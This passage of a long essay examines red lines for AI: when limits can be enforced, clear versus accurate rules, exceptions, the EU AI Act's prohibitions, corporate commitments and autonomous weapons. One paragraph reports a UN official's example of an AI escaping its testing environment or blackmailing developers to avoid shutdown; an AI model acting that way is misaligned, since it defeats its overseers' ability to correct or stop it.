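| Capability | The program has no connection to the system that sends refusals | Before the office starts using it | Blocks harmless refusals too, such as those of duplicate claims |
| Use | An officer must examine each recommended refusal and decide | While the office is working | Nominal approval looks the same on paper |
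| Effect | No family may lose its home through the program's mistake | After a family has lost its home | Comes too late for that family |

Whether a red line holds depends a good deal on when it can be enforced. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that regulators can test a capability before a product's release, but can act against a use or an outcome only after someone has misbehaved or come to harm. The jurisdictions it covers concentrate on uses, while the international debate about red lines is largely about capability limits, which would require developers to show before release that a model lacks a given dangerous capability.

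A banned capability can be tested for beforehand, but few capabilities serve only one purpose. A model that finds security flaws in software helps both attackers and the defenders who fix those flaws, and banning the capability would take the model away from both. A limit on use lets defenders keep it, provided somebody can tell them from the attackers.

A limit on behaviour, under which a system refuses dangerous requests, lies in between. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which considers how the United States might reassure its rivals about its AI, predicts that it would be difficult to build a system that has a dangerous capability but reliably refuses to use it. The paper also predicts that rivals would find it hard to verify either that a system lacked the capability or that it would always refuse. The benefits office has an easier problem, because it can choose not to connect the program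 to the system that sends benefit refusals.

### Stopping short of the harm

A line often has to lie some way before the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a company tests its models for a dangerous skill on a scale where real harm becomes possible at 100. The test can give a reading up to 10 points too low, and the skill grows by up to 8 points a month. The company tests every three months and needs another month to stop a project. To be sure of stopping in time, it must act at a reading of

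100 − 10 − 8 × (3 + 1) = 58.

A developer whose model scores 60 can truthfully say that it is harmless and make a good case for an exception. The reason to stop is that the developer might discover the danger too late to act. If the developer tested every month, it could move the line to 74, since 100 − 10 − 8 × (1 + 1) = 74. Better checking therefore benefits the developers whom the line restricts, because it lets them safely go further.

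These figures assume that the company knows how fast the skill can grow and where harm begins. It usually knows neither, so people will disagree about the margin. They may do better to settle on a figure they can defend than to keep looking for the correct one, as Williams's distinction between reasonable and effective lines suggests.

### Clear rules and accurate rules

One researcher interviewed in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger that prompted it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Both may be right, since a rule that fits the danger poorly can still protect people better than a closer-fitting one.

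Suppose the benefits office's program recommends 3,000 refusals a year, 600 of which would cause serious hardship, and an officer needs an hour to decide each one properly. A clear rule would require an officer to decide all 3,000, while an accurate rule would require this only for the 600 that would cause serious hardship. If everyone applied the accurate rule perfectly, it would protect people in hardship just as well with 600 hours of work instead of 3,000.

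But managers who are short of staff have a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly. If they count only 200 of the 600 cases as serious, the other 400 families in hardship never have an officer decide their case, and nobody can easily prove that the managers broke the rule. The clear rule then takes 2,800 more hours and protects 400 more families, which is seven hours per additional family. If the managers are conscientious and recognise 570 of the cases, the clear rule takes 2,430 more hours and protects only 30 more families, which is 81 hours per additional family. So a clear but crude rule is most useful where the people applying it would gain by misreading a subtler one.

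People can follow the wording of a clear rule and still defeat its purpose. An office that is forbidden to let its program refuse claims might have it keep asking for more documents until the claimants give up. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) makes a similar complaint about rules for AI systems. A rule against explaining how to make a controlled drug has to cover every drug, wording and context, so the people who write it keep adding cases after something has gone wrong. The paper proposes red lines against the patterns of reasoning that produce dangerous outputs. These would cover cases nobody had listed, but they might be harder to enforce because reasoning is harder to observe than an answer.

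*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* combines a general rule with specific checks. Its highest principle is that an AI system acting alone and beyond its authority must not grossly harm people's lives, dignity or rights, or evade legitimate human control. The paper concedes that nobody can apply words like "harm" and "human control" mechanically, so designers have to turn the principle into definite prohibitions. In the benefits office, the principle would give designers a reason to prohibit endless requests for documents, and inspectors would check the system against the list of prohibitions.

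A short rule can still be unclear. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues for a list of absolute limits short enough for anyone to remember. He warns that unclear rules become negotiable and that violations of a long document are hard to spot. His suggested entries include "Do not deceive" and "Do not cause harm". These are easy to remember, but people would disagree about whether an AI agent breaks them when it keeps a surprise party secret or drafts a lawful eviction notice. "Do not send a refusal" is just as short, and anyone can tell whether the program has obeyed it.

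### What an exception costs

An exception to a red line can lead to more wrongful uses than rightful ones, which is easy to overlook when the people writing it have a good case in mind. Suppose a country forbids its police to use live face recognition in the street except to find kidnapped children. Over several years, officers consider using it 100,000 times, and 100 of these cases involve a kidnapped child. If they claim the exception in all 100 and wrongly claim it in 1% of the other 99,900, they will carry out 100 rightful searches and 999 wrongful ones.

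This can happen even if the officers are honest. Genuine cases are so rare that even a small rate of mistakes produces many more wrongful searches than rightful ones. Suppose a judge must approve each search first, and rejects 90% of the unjustified requests and 5% of the justified ones. That leaves about 100 wrongful searches and 95 rightful ones. This is a large improvement, but the police must look for five of the children without the cameras.

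An exception is therefore safest when someone with no stake in the case must approve it beforehand and keep a record that others can inspect. If nobody can check how often officials claim the exception, the country may be better off without it. That depends on how the harm of a wrongful search compares with the good of finding a child, and many people would accept ten wrongful searches for one rescue.

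### The case against absolute limits

The obvious objection to a limit without exceptions is that it will sometimes forbid the best thing to do. If everyone can see that crossing the line would save lives and hurt nobody, refusing to cross it seems irrational. Moor's counterexamples to the maxims about computers rely on this reasoning.

The best reply concerns how often people are wrong when they believe they have found such a case. Imagine 100 occasions on which the people in charge are convinced that crossing a line would do good. They are right on 90 of them and gain 1 unit of benefit each time, but on the other 10 they lose 20 units each time. Crossing on every occasion gives

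90 × 1 − 10 × 20 = −110,

so they should keep the line even though they would be right nine times out of ten. They can't escape this by crossing only in the clearest cases, if the ten mistakes looked just as clear at the time. But if each mistake cost only 5 units, crossing would gain 40 units overall and the line would be too strict. Absolute limits are therefore easiest to justify where mistakes are catastrophic or irreversible, and hard to justify for most of what a benefits office does.

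Absolute limits also become outdated. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. The rule made some sense for heavy steam engines that frightened horses, but a version of it survived until 1896, when motor cars were already on the roads.

People can deal with this by agreeing to review a line only on fixed dates. The benefits office might review its rule every three years and let any change take effect a year later, so weakening the rule would not help managers clear this winter's backlog. Because of the delay, the office will keep a rule for some time after everyone knows it is outdated. Reviews can also become a series of small concessions, unless the reviewers compare each new version with the original.

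### When is a score a decision?

Exceptions can weaken a limit on how a system is used. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law restricts serious decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a contract or explicit consent can permit them. The person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. However, consent is a doubtful safeguard for someone who needs a flat when every landlord uses the same software.

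Nominal approval is one way around the word "solely", and in 2023 the EU's highest court considered another. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells this score to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

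SCHUFA, which could explain the score, denied having decided anything. If the court had accepted this, the woman would have had nobody to ask, because the bank that made the decision couldn't explain the score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

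The ruling is based on what decides the outcome in practice, not on the form of the arrangement. The same reasoning would apply to the recruiter who reads only the top ten files. But the ruling doesn't define "strongly". A bank that refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores clearly relies strongly on the scores, but it is much less clear whether one that refuses 600 does. A fixed threshold would be easier to apply, but also easier to evade. If the threshold were 90%, the bank could lend to 101 of the 1,000, chosen by lot, and automatically refuse the rest.

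An accurate but vague rule may be better than a clear one here, because the court can examine how a bank actually behaves, and banks have every reason to exploit a numerical threshold. Oddly, this makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on its customers, since the same score counts as a decision when a bank follows it but only as information when a telephone company gives it little weight. A regulator could get better evidence of how much loan officers rely on the score by planting errors in their files, as the benefits office did with claims.

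Lawmakers can also move the line by changing its exceptions. Article 22's exception for contracts applies only where full automation is "necessary". In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could meet this condition even if a person could have made the decision, which would make the exception much easier to use.

### How "red lines" became "critical concerns"

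Some limits weaken before they come into force. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. In a newspaper article in April 2019, just after the guidelines came out, one of the experts, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, wrote that he and a colleague had been responsible for drafting red lines, the things Europe should never do with AI. Their proposals included bans on lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand and control.

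Metzinger wrote that the group's chair, a former president of Nokia, amiably asked whether they could take out the word "non-negotiable". Members from industry and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines use the phrase "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger counted only four ethicists in the group and called the result ethics washing, although he also thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

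This is one participant's account, and those who objected may have had better reasons than he acknowledges. The guidelines were voluntary, so calling a limit non-negotiable would not have bound anyone. Calling the limits concerns instead of red lines still mattered, because it allowed them to be weighed against benefits. Some of the content later became law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for a law on AI banned social scoring by public authorities, and the final law extended the ban to companies. The law does not cover military systems, so it left out the proposed limit on weapons.

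### What the EU now prohibits

That law, the AI Act, lists its prohibited practices in Article 5. Eight of them have applied since February 2025, as Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, notes, and an amendment added the last two in this table:

| Prohibited practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if it materially distorts their behaviour and does, or probably will do, significant harm |
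| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same |
| Social scoring | Only if people suffer treatment that is disproportionate or unrelated to where the data came from |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if it rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Collecting face images indiscriminately for recognition databases | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
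| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Allowed for certain searches, with approval |
| Making sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person | Allowed with that person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Allowed only where national law provides a defence |

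The ban on collecting face images is closest to a red line in the strict sense, because it does not depend on a purpose or on proof of harm. The ban on inferring emotions is also fairly easy to check, although its boundary is rather arbitrary. It prohibits a call centre from using software to judge whether its staff sound cheerful, but not whether its customers sound angry. The rule against manipulation fits the danger better, but it is harder to apply, because an inspector would have to show that a technique changed what people did and that significant harm was at least likely.

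The rule on live biometric identification has the most elaborate exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law to allow this, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if it is refused. This is close to the safest kind of exception, but looser rules cover searches of recorded footage, so police who are barred from identifying a passer-by live may still be able to identify that person from a recording the next day.

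The newest bans, which cover nudification apps, took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Their wording, set out in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), combines several kinds of limit. A provider breaks the rule if the system's intended purpose is to make nudified images, or if its design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. A person or business that uses the system breaks the rule only by using it to make such images.

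An app that advertises undressing people in photographs is plainly illegal under this wording. A general image generator is a harder case, because its provider has to prevent abuse "reliably" but the rule sets no figure for what counts as reliable. A generator that blocks 99.9% of a million attempts still produces 1,000 images. Lawmakers accepted some vagueness because a clearer ban, covering every system that could ever produce such an image, would probably remove most image generators from the market.

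The amendment shows that a law with fixed prohibitions can still change, and that change doesn't always weaken it. The European Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 as part of a package intended to simplify the law, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the package also delayed some of the Act's requirements and eased the obligations of smaller organisations. The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of prohibitions needs changing, which is roughly the kind of scheduled review that keeps a red line from going out of date.

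A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. Small and medium-sized companies pay at most the lower of the two amounts, as Jarovsky notes, so the maker of a nudification app with a turnover of €2 million risks no more than €140,000. The smallest operators may be the hardest to deter, since they can close down and reopen under another name.

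Whether the fines deter anyone also depends on who checks for violations. National authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 5, while the Commission supervises the general-purpose models on which many products rely. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, Euronews reported on what it called the first test of the rules in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). That test concerned incidents at AI laboratories, which fall under the rules for models and not under Article 5.

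### Promises that companies make to themselves

Companies know their own systems better than any inspector and can adopt limits much faster than parliaments, but they can also drop those limits faster. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a military project, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including surveillance that violates international norms and weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. In February 2025 it removed the list. To explain the change, two executives said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Google now promises oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, and says it will go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

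That last condition requires Google to weigh benefits against risks in each case, which a red line is supposed to rule out. The new policy may well lead to better decisions if the company does this honestly. But outsiders can hardly tell whether it has weighed the benefits correctly, while they could easily tell if it had broken the old promise.

Promises about dangerous capabilities usually contain an exception from the beginning. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI developers signed commitments that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* treats as the start of threshold-based limits in AI. The developers promised to name the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Each company decides what counts as adequate, usually when it has a product waiting to be released.

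Anthropic had gone further in 2023 by promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. It gave up this unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. This is a serious argument, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one. But Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have rivals, and a promise to stop has little value if it lasts only until stopping would hurt the company. A promise that depended from the start on what rivals did would have been weaker but more believable.

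In the same month, Anthropic kept to a different limit. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement, the company had a $200 million contract with the US defence department, which wanted to be free to use its model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department and said it included similar protections.

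Anthropic may have kept this limit and dropped the other because the two limits depend on rivals in different ways. A pause is meant to make the world safer, but it may not do so if nobody else pauses. A refusal to take part in mass surveillance keeps the company out of it even if a competitor takes the contract. However, the refusal can achieve little alone, since a government that wants a capability can look for another supplier.

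The dispute also raised the question of who should decide what the armed forces do. The department argued that elected officials and the law should, and that a supplier should not have a veto. This is a strong argument against letting companies make policy. But a supplier that declines some kinds of work does not stop the government from doing it, and the government can usually refuse the terms and buy elsewhere. A refusal becomes more like a veto if only one company has a system good enough for the purpose.

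### Who may draw the line?

Limiting everyone takes much more authority than a company needs to limit itself, so the people who want general limits have turned to governments. In September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. They ask governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

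The organisers give examples of red lines without endorsing particular ones, and the examples vary a lot in how easy they would be to apply. One would forbid giving an AI system the power to launch nuclear weapons. This rule is very clear, and the United States and China have already agreed that humans should control these weapons. But neither country lets the other inspect its command system, so compliance would not be easy to check. Another example would forbid using systems with "demonstrably" superhuman powers of persuasion to manipulate large populations. To enforce it, someone would have to measure how persuasive a system is and prove that it was used to manipulate people.

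The Global Call cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that such agreements can work. The convention's inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. This is an encouraging precedent for diplomacy but less so for verification, because inspectors can weigh a chemical and watch it burn, whereas a developer can copy a model in minutes. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, one researcher at a leading AI company said that verifying compliance with limits on automated AI research would be "a nightmare". The Global Call proposes an independent technical body, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, but this body would first have to develop tests for compliance.

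In July 2026 Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) also called for prohibitions on AI systems and uses that threaten human rights, citing the erosion of human dignity and agency. In September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains for agreed red lines and independent verification. He did so in his opening speech to the Human Rights Council, *HRC63* (2026), where he also said that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, interprets this as a capability threshold. It has the same weakness as limits on effects, because people would learn that a system had crossed it only when the system escaped. Developers would need a test for the ability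 to escape, and would have to stop some way before a system gained that ability.

The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand on November 30, 2026, a month before the Global Call's deadline. He wants nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposed guardrails are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts can check them, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. Almost any government could sign this, partly because it does not define control. A government whose officials approve 240 recommendations a day could claim to meet it. Much will depend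 on the standards Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish for the G20 to discuss.

Türk and Burnham give different answers about who has the standing to draw such lines. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) describes an open letter in which Türk wrote that no company should decide by itself which risks the world must accept, and that no country can govern the technology alone. Burnham said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. A town with a chemical plant has a similar problem. The owner knows the process best and the town council is accountable to its voters, but the villages downriver share the danger of a spill and have no say in what the owner or the council decides.

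Few countries host the companies that build the most capable models, so most of the world is affected by decisions made elsewhere. This is a good reason for an international agreement, but such an agreement would be hard to reach and not entirely legitimate. China is one of the two leading countries in AI, and its government does not face competitive elections. Unless the agreement leaves China out, it will rest partly on the consent of rulers whom their people cannot vote out. The organisers of the Global Call accept that red lines are the minimum on which states can agree. That minimum may be enough for nuclear launch decisions, but it probably won't protect a tenant from a bad credit score.

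Türk also pointed out that the generation now entering adulthood will live with the results of decisions in which it has no say. No procedure can fully consult people about a future they haven't reached, but some decisions leave them more choice than others. Parliament could repeal the red flag rule once cars had improved, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model after thousands of people have copied it. It seems reasonable to require less authority for imposing a limit that others can lift than for taking a step that nobody can reverse. But a ban can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies because it delayed a cure.

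## Should a machine be allowed to choose whom to kill?

A ban on autonomous weapons is probably the most thoroughly argued red line proposed for machines. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines these weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. An ordinary guided missile doesn't qualify, because a person chose its target. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon probably won't know whom or what it will strike, or when and where.

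Many objections to autonomous weapons would disappear if the weapons got better. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that human rights groups worry a machine will fail to recognise an injured or surrendering soldier, but engineers may one day solve this problem. A permanent ban needs an objection that would still hold however much the weapons improved. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, says that letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies raises a fundamental ethical concern, "not something that you can fix with better technology".

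### A death that nobody considered

The philosopher Peter Asaro gave an early version of this objection in 2012. He argued that the right to life forbids arbitrary killing, and that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has made an informed judgment that it is justified. He thought an automatic process could not make that judgment, just as it could not replace a court, because a person has to interpret the law and the evidence in each case.

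A year later Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked all countries to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots until they had agreed on rules. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. He also argued that using them removes a moment of deliberation. In that moment, a soldier who is legally entitled to shoot may notice that the enemy is a terrified teenager and let him go.

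In 2016, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the argument in terms of respect. He drew on Thomas Nagel's idea that even people who are trying to kill each other must still treat each other as persons. Sparrow thought that an army that sends out machines to kill whoever fits a description treats its enemies like vermin. He admitted that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as with the treatment of corpses.

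According to all three, a death is wrong in a further way if no person has considered it, even when the victim was a lawful target and the machine made no mistake. This objection resembles Susienka's complaint about sentences that nobody stands behind, but it is harder to defend in war. A court owes a defendant a hearing, whereas the law of war generally lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers for their status alone, even when they are asleep. The object formula doesn't settle the matter either, since the German court allowed the state to shoot at attackers.

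### Does it matter to the person killed?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubted in 2016 that a victim's dignity depends on who or what makes the decision. An attack may violate people's dignity by terrorising or humiliating them, but a bomb does this equally whether a pilot or a program releases it. This argument is not decisive, because people can be wronged without noticing. A judge who sentences a man without opening his file wrongs him even if the man never finds out.

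Ordinary weapons pose a harder problem for the dignity argument. An artillery crew that shells a wood 20 kilometres away has considered the wood, but not the individual people in it. If a death is worse whenever nobody has considered the person who dies, much of the killing in modern wars has the same fault. Its defenders could reply that a commander need only consider the attack. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon over the same wood for ten minutes seems to have considered the attack as much as the gunners did.

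A 2025 article in *Ethics and Information Technology* argued that a weapon which extends its user's will remains under human control. If that is right, nobody has to approve each strike, provided that the weapon does what its user wants. The argument works well when the user's intention is definite. An officer who wants to destroy the tanks on a certain road has already settled nearly everything that matters, and the weapon only has to find the tanks. The argument works less well if the officer wants to kill the enemy fighters in a town. Somebody then has to judge whether a man walking past a bakery with a rifle is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer on his way to guard his sheep, which is an evaluative decision the officer has not made.

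How far a person has considered a death depends on how tightly they limited where and when the weapon could strike. A commander who has been watching a trench and sends a weapon there for ten minutes knows roughly who will die, while one who releases hundreds of drones over a province for a month does not. The dignity argument therefore supports limits on place and time more clearly than it supports a ban on every weapon that picks its own targets.

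### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known argument for autonomous weapons, that they could break the laws of war less often than people do. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating civilians and fewer than half agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. A machine feels no anger and has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until a target is confirmed before it fires.

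People under stress also tend to see what they expect to see. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members believed a fighter was diving at them, although the ship's computer system showed the aircraft climbing. Heyns accepted part of this case, acknowledging that robots would not act out of revenge or panic and do not rape.

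Arkin's claim is about future machines, and he too favoured a moratorium until they met the standard. If they do meet it, more people will die under a ban. Suppose human troops wrongly kill 10 civilians in every 1,000 attacks and machines would kill 6. An army that uses human troops then kills 4 more civilians per 1,000 attacks so that a person can consider each death. Most civilians in the area would surely prefer the machines.

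The total number of civilian deaths also depends on how many attacks there are. A government that risks none of its own soldiers may attack more readily, and at these rates the machines would kill more civilians than the troops if the number of attacks rose by more than two-thirds. The government also decides how certain a machine must be before it fires. Soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot at civilians, but a machine built to obey will fire at a lower threshold if the government sets one. Arkin's argument therefore depends on how armies would use the machines, and there is little evidence about that yet.

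Human control alone does not protect civilians. NPR cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and people were still controlling those drones remotely.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Sparrow had raised a different objection in 2007. If an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who are surrendering, its programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, the commander may have been unable to predict it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. That could leave nobody who can fairly be held responsible, which is the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use a weapon that leaves such a gap.

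Hinds says that the commander remains accountable for making sure that any use of force is lawful. The law can hold the commander accountable, but Sparrow asked whether that would be fair. It often would be, since sending out a weapon known to be unpredictable is reckless, but it may not be if the commander had good reason to trust the weapon.

Human mistakes in war often leave nobody to blame either, because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. Autonomous weapons might make this existing problem more common. The responsibility argument is therefore a good reason to ban unpredictable weapons, but less so for reliable ones.

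### From mines to people

Armies have been delegating parts of the decision to kill for a long time:

| Weapon | What people settle | What the weapon settles |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Where to lay it | Nothing beyond whether something has set it off, so it kills soldiers and children alike |
| Missile defence on a warship | When to switch on the automatic mode | Which incoming missiles to shoot down |
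| Radar-hunting drone, such as Israel's Harpy | Which area to search | Which radar to dive into |
| Attack drone that resists jamming | Which vehicle to hit | How to steer the last stretch after losing its signal |
| Drone that hunts people | Which area to search, and for what sort of person | Whom to kill |

Most of these steps had good reasons. A missile that appears 20 kilometres away and flies at 800 metres a second arrives in 25 seconds, which leaves a sailor little time to approve anything. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack alone is much more useful. But each step makes the next one cheaper, as the plain cameras did in Volokh's example. Engineers who have built a drone that recognises tanks can reuse much of its hardware and software to make it recognise people.

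It is unclear whether anyone has let a machine choose whom to kill. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, and that it was programmed to attack without a connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that it had killed anyone in this way, and the drone's manufacturer denied that it could attack without an operator's command. In August 2026 the Irish Times reported that fully autonomous weapons were not known to have been used against people, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that armed drones able to strike independently have already been deployed in a few cases, though not widely.

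The mine is the oldest weapon in the table and the least discriminating, so the history is not a steady slide towards more machine authority. Most countries have reversed this step, and more than 160 joined a 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. The ban lasted for decades in countries that felt safe, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, whose armies thought they might need mines, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

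A rule that a person must approve every use of force would be simple, but it would disable the warship's defences, which few navies would accept. Any workable red line therefore has to permit some weapons that choose their own targets.

### The line the Red Cross proposes

In 2021 the Red Cross proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any designed or used to attack people. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that the organisation's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, repeated the call for both bans in August 2026.

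The Red Cross does not want to ban the rest. "It's not about banning all autonomous weapon systems," its official Cordula Droege says in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026). The 2021 proposal would restrict them instead:

- They could attack only certain targets, such as objects that are military by nature.
- Their users would have to limit the area, the duration and the scale of force, so that a person could still judge a specific attack.
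- Armies could use them only in certain situations, for example where no civilians are present.
- A person would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off in time.

These limits fit the dignity argument well, because they bring a commander closer to considering the deaths an attack will cause. They would also let warships keep their missile defences.

The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses the danger but is hard to apply, because no weapon is perfectly predictable and the proposal gives no figure for how predictable is enough. The ban on targeting people is much clearer, but dignity alone doesn't explain why it protects a soldier on foot and not the crew of a tank. A tank usually has three or four people inside, and if a machine selects it as a target, their deaths get no more human consideration than the soldier's would.

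The best explanation of the difference is practical. A battle tank is a military object whoever is in it, and is rarely used for anything else. A person may be a civilian, a fighter who has just been wounded, or someone trying to surrender. A machine that targets people has to make these distinctions, and an error kills someone whom the law protects. But this explanation depends on what machines can do. If they became better than soldiers at recognising surrender, Hinds could still object to their killing people, but she would need another reason to treat the tank crew differently.

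Supporters of Arkin can also object that the ban would forbid careful machines as well as careless ones. The usual defence of a rule without exceptions applies here, because armies at war are poor judges of whether their own weapons are careful enough, and the people harmed by a misjudgment are on the other side.

Enforcing the line would be difficult. An inspector can count mines, but a drone that hunts tanks may look exactly like one that hunts people, and its owner could change its purpose with new software. A strike that a person approved also looks the same from the ground as one that nobody approved. States could keep signed logs of each attack and let investigators examine them afterwards, but they would have to trust those investigators with military secrets. A ban may still help without inspections, since it would give manufacturers and officers a reason to refuse to build or use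 the weapons, and would make them harder for others to buy. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or even build.

### What governments would sign

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023, UN Secretary-General Guterres and Red Cross president Spoljaric asked them to agree on binding rules by 2026 (UN News, 2023). The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the last good opportunity to start negotiations. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening them, and that around 100 countries supported a binding agreement.

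The 128 parties to the convention decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the negotiators announced that they would "elaborate" an instrument and that a group of experts would report back in 2028. The negotiators did not state in the decision that the instrument would be legally binding.

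Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but admitted that one could also see it as falling short. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty. Supporters of a ban could write a treaty outside the consensus process, as opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too.

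Three days after the conference, Spoljaric took the matter to the UN Security Council. In her statement, *ICRC president*, Spoljaric (2026) said that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Deeb (2026), in *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons*, reports her warning that governments must set limits now, because limits won't come from the technology itself and the weapons will be harder to control once they are widespread. She also warned that systems that only advise people whom to attack, though not autonomous weapons, could produce unlawful targeting decisions on a large scale.

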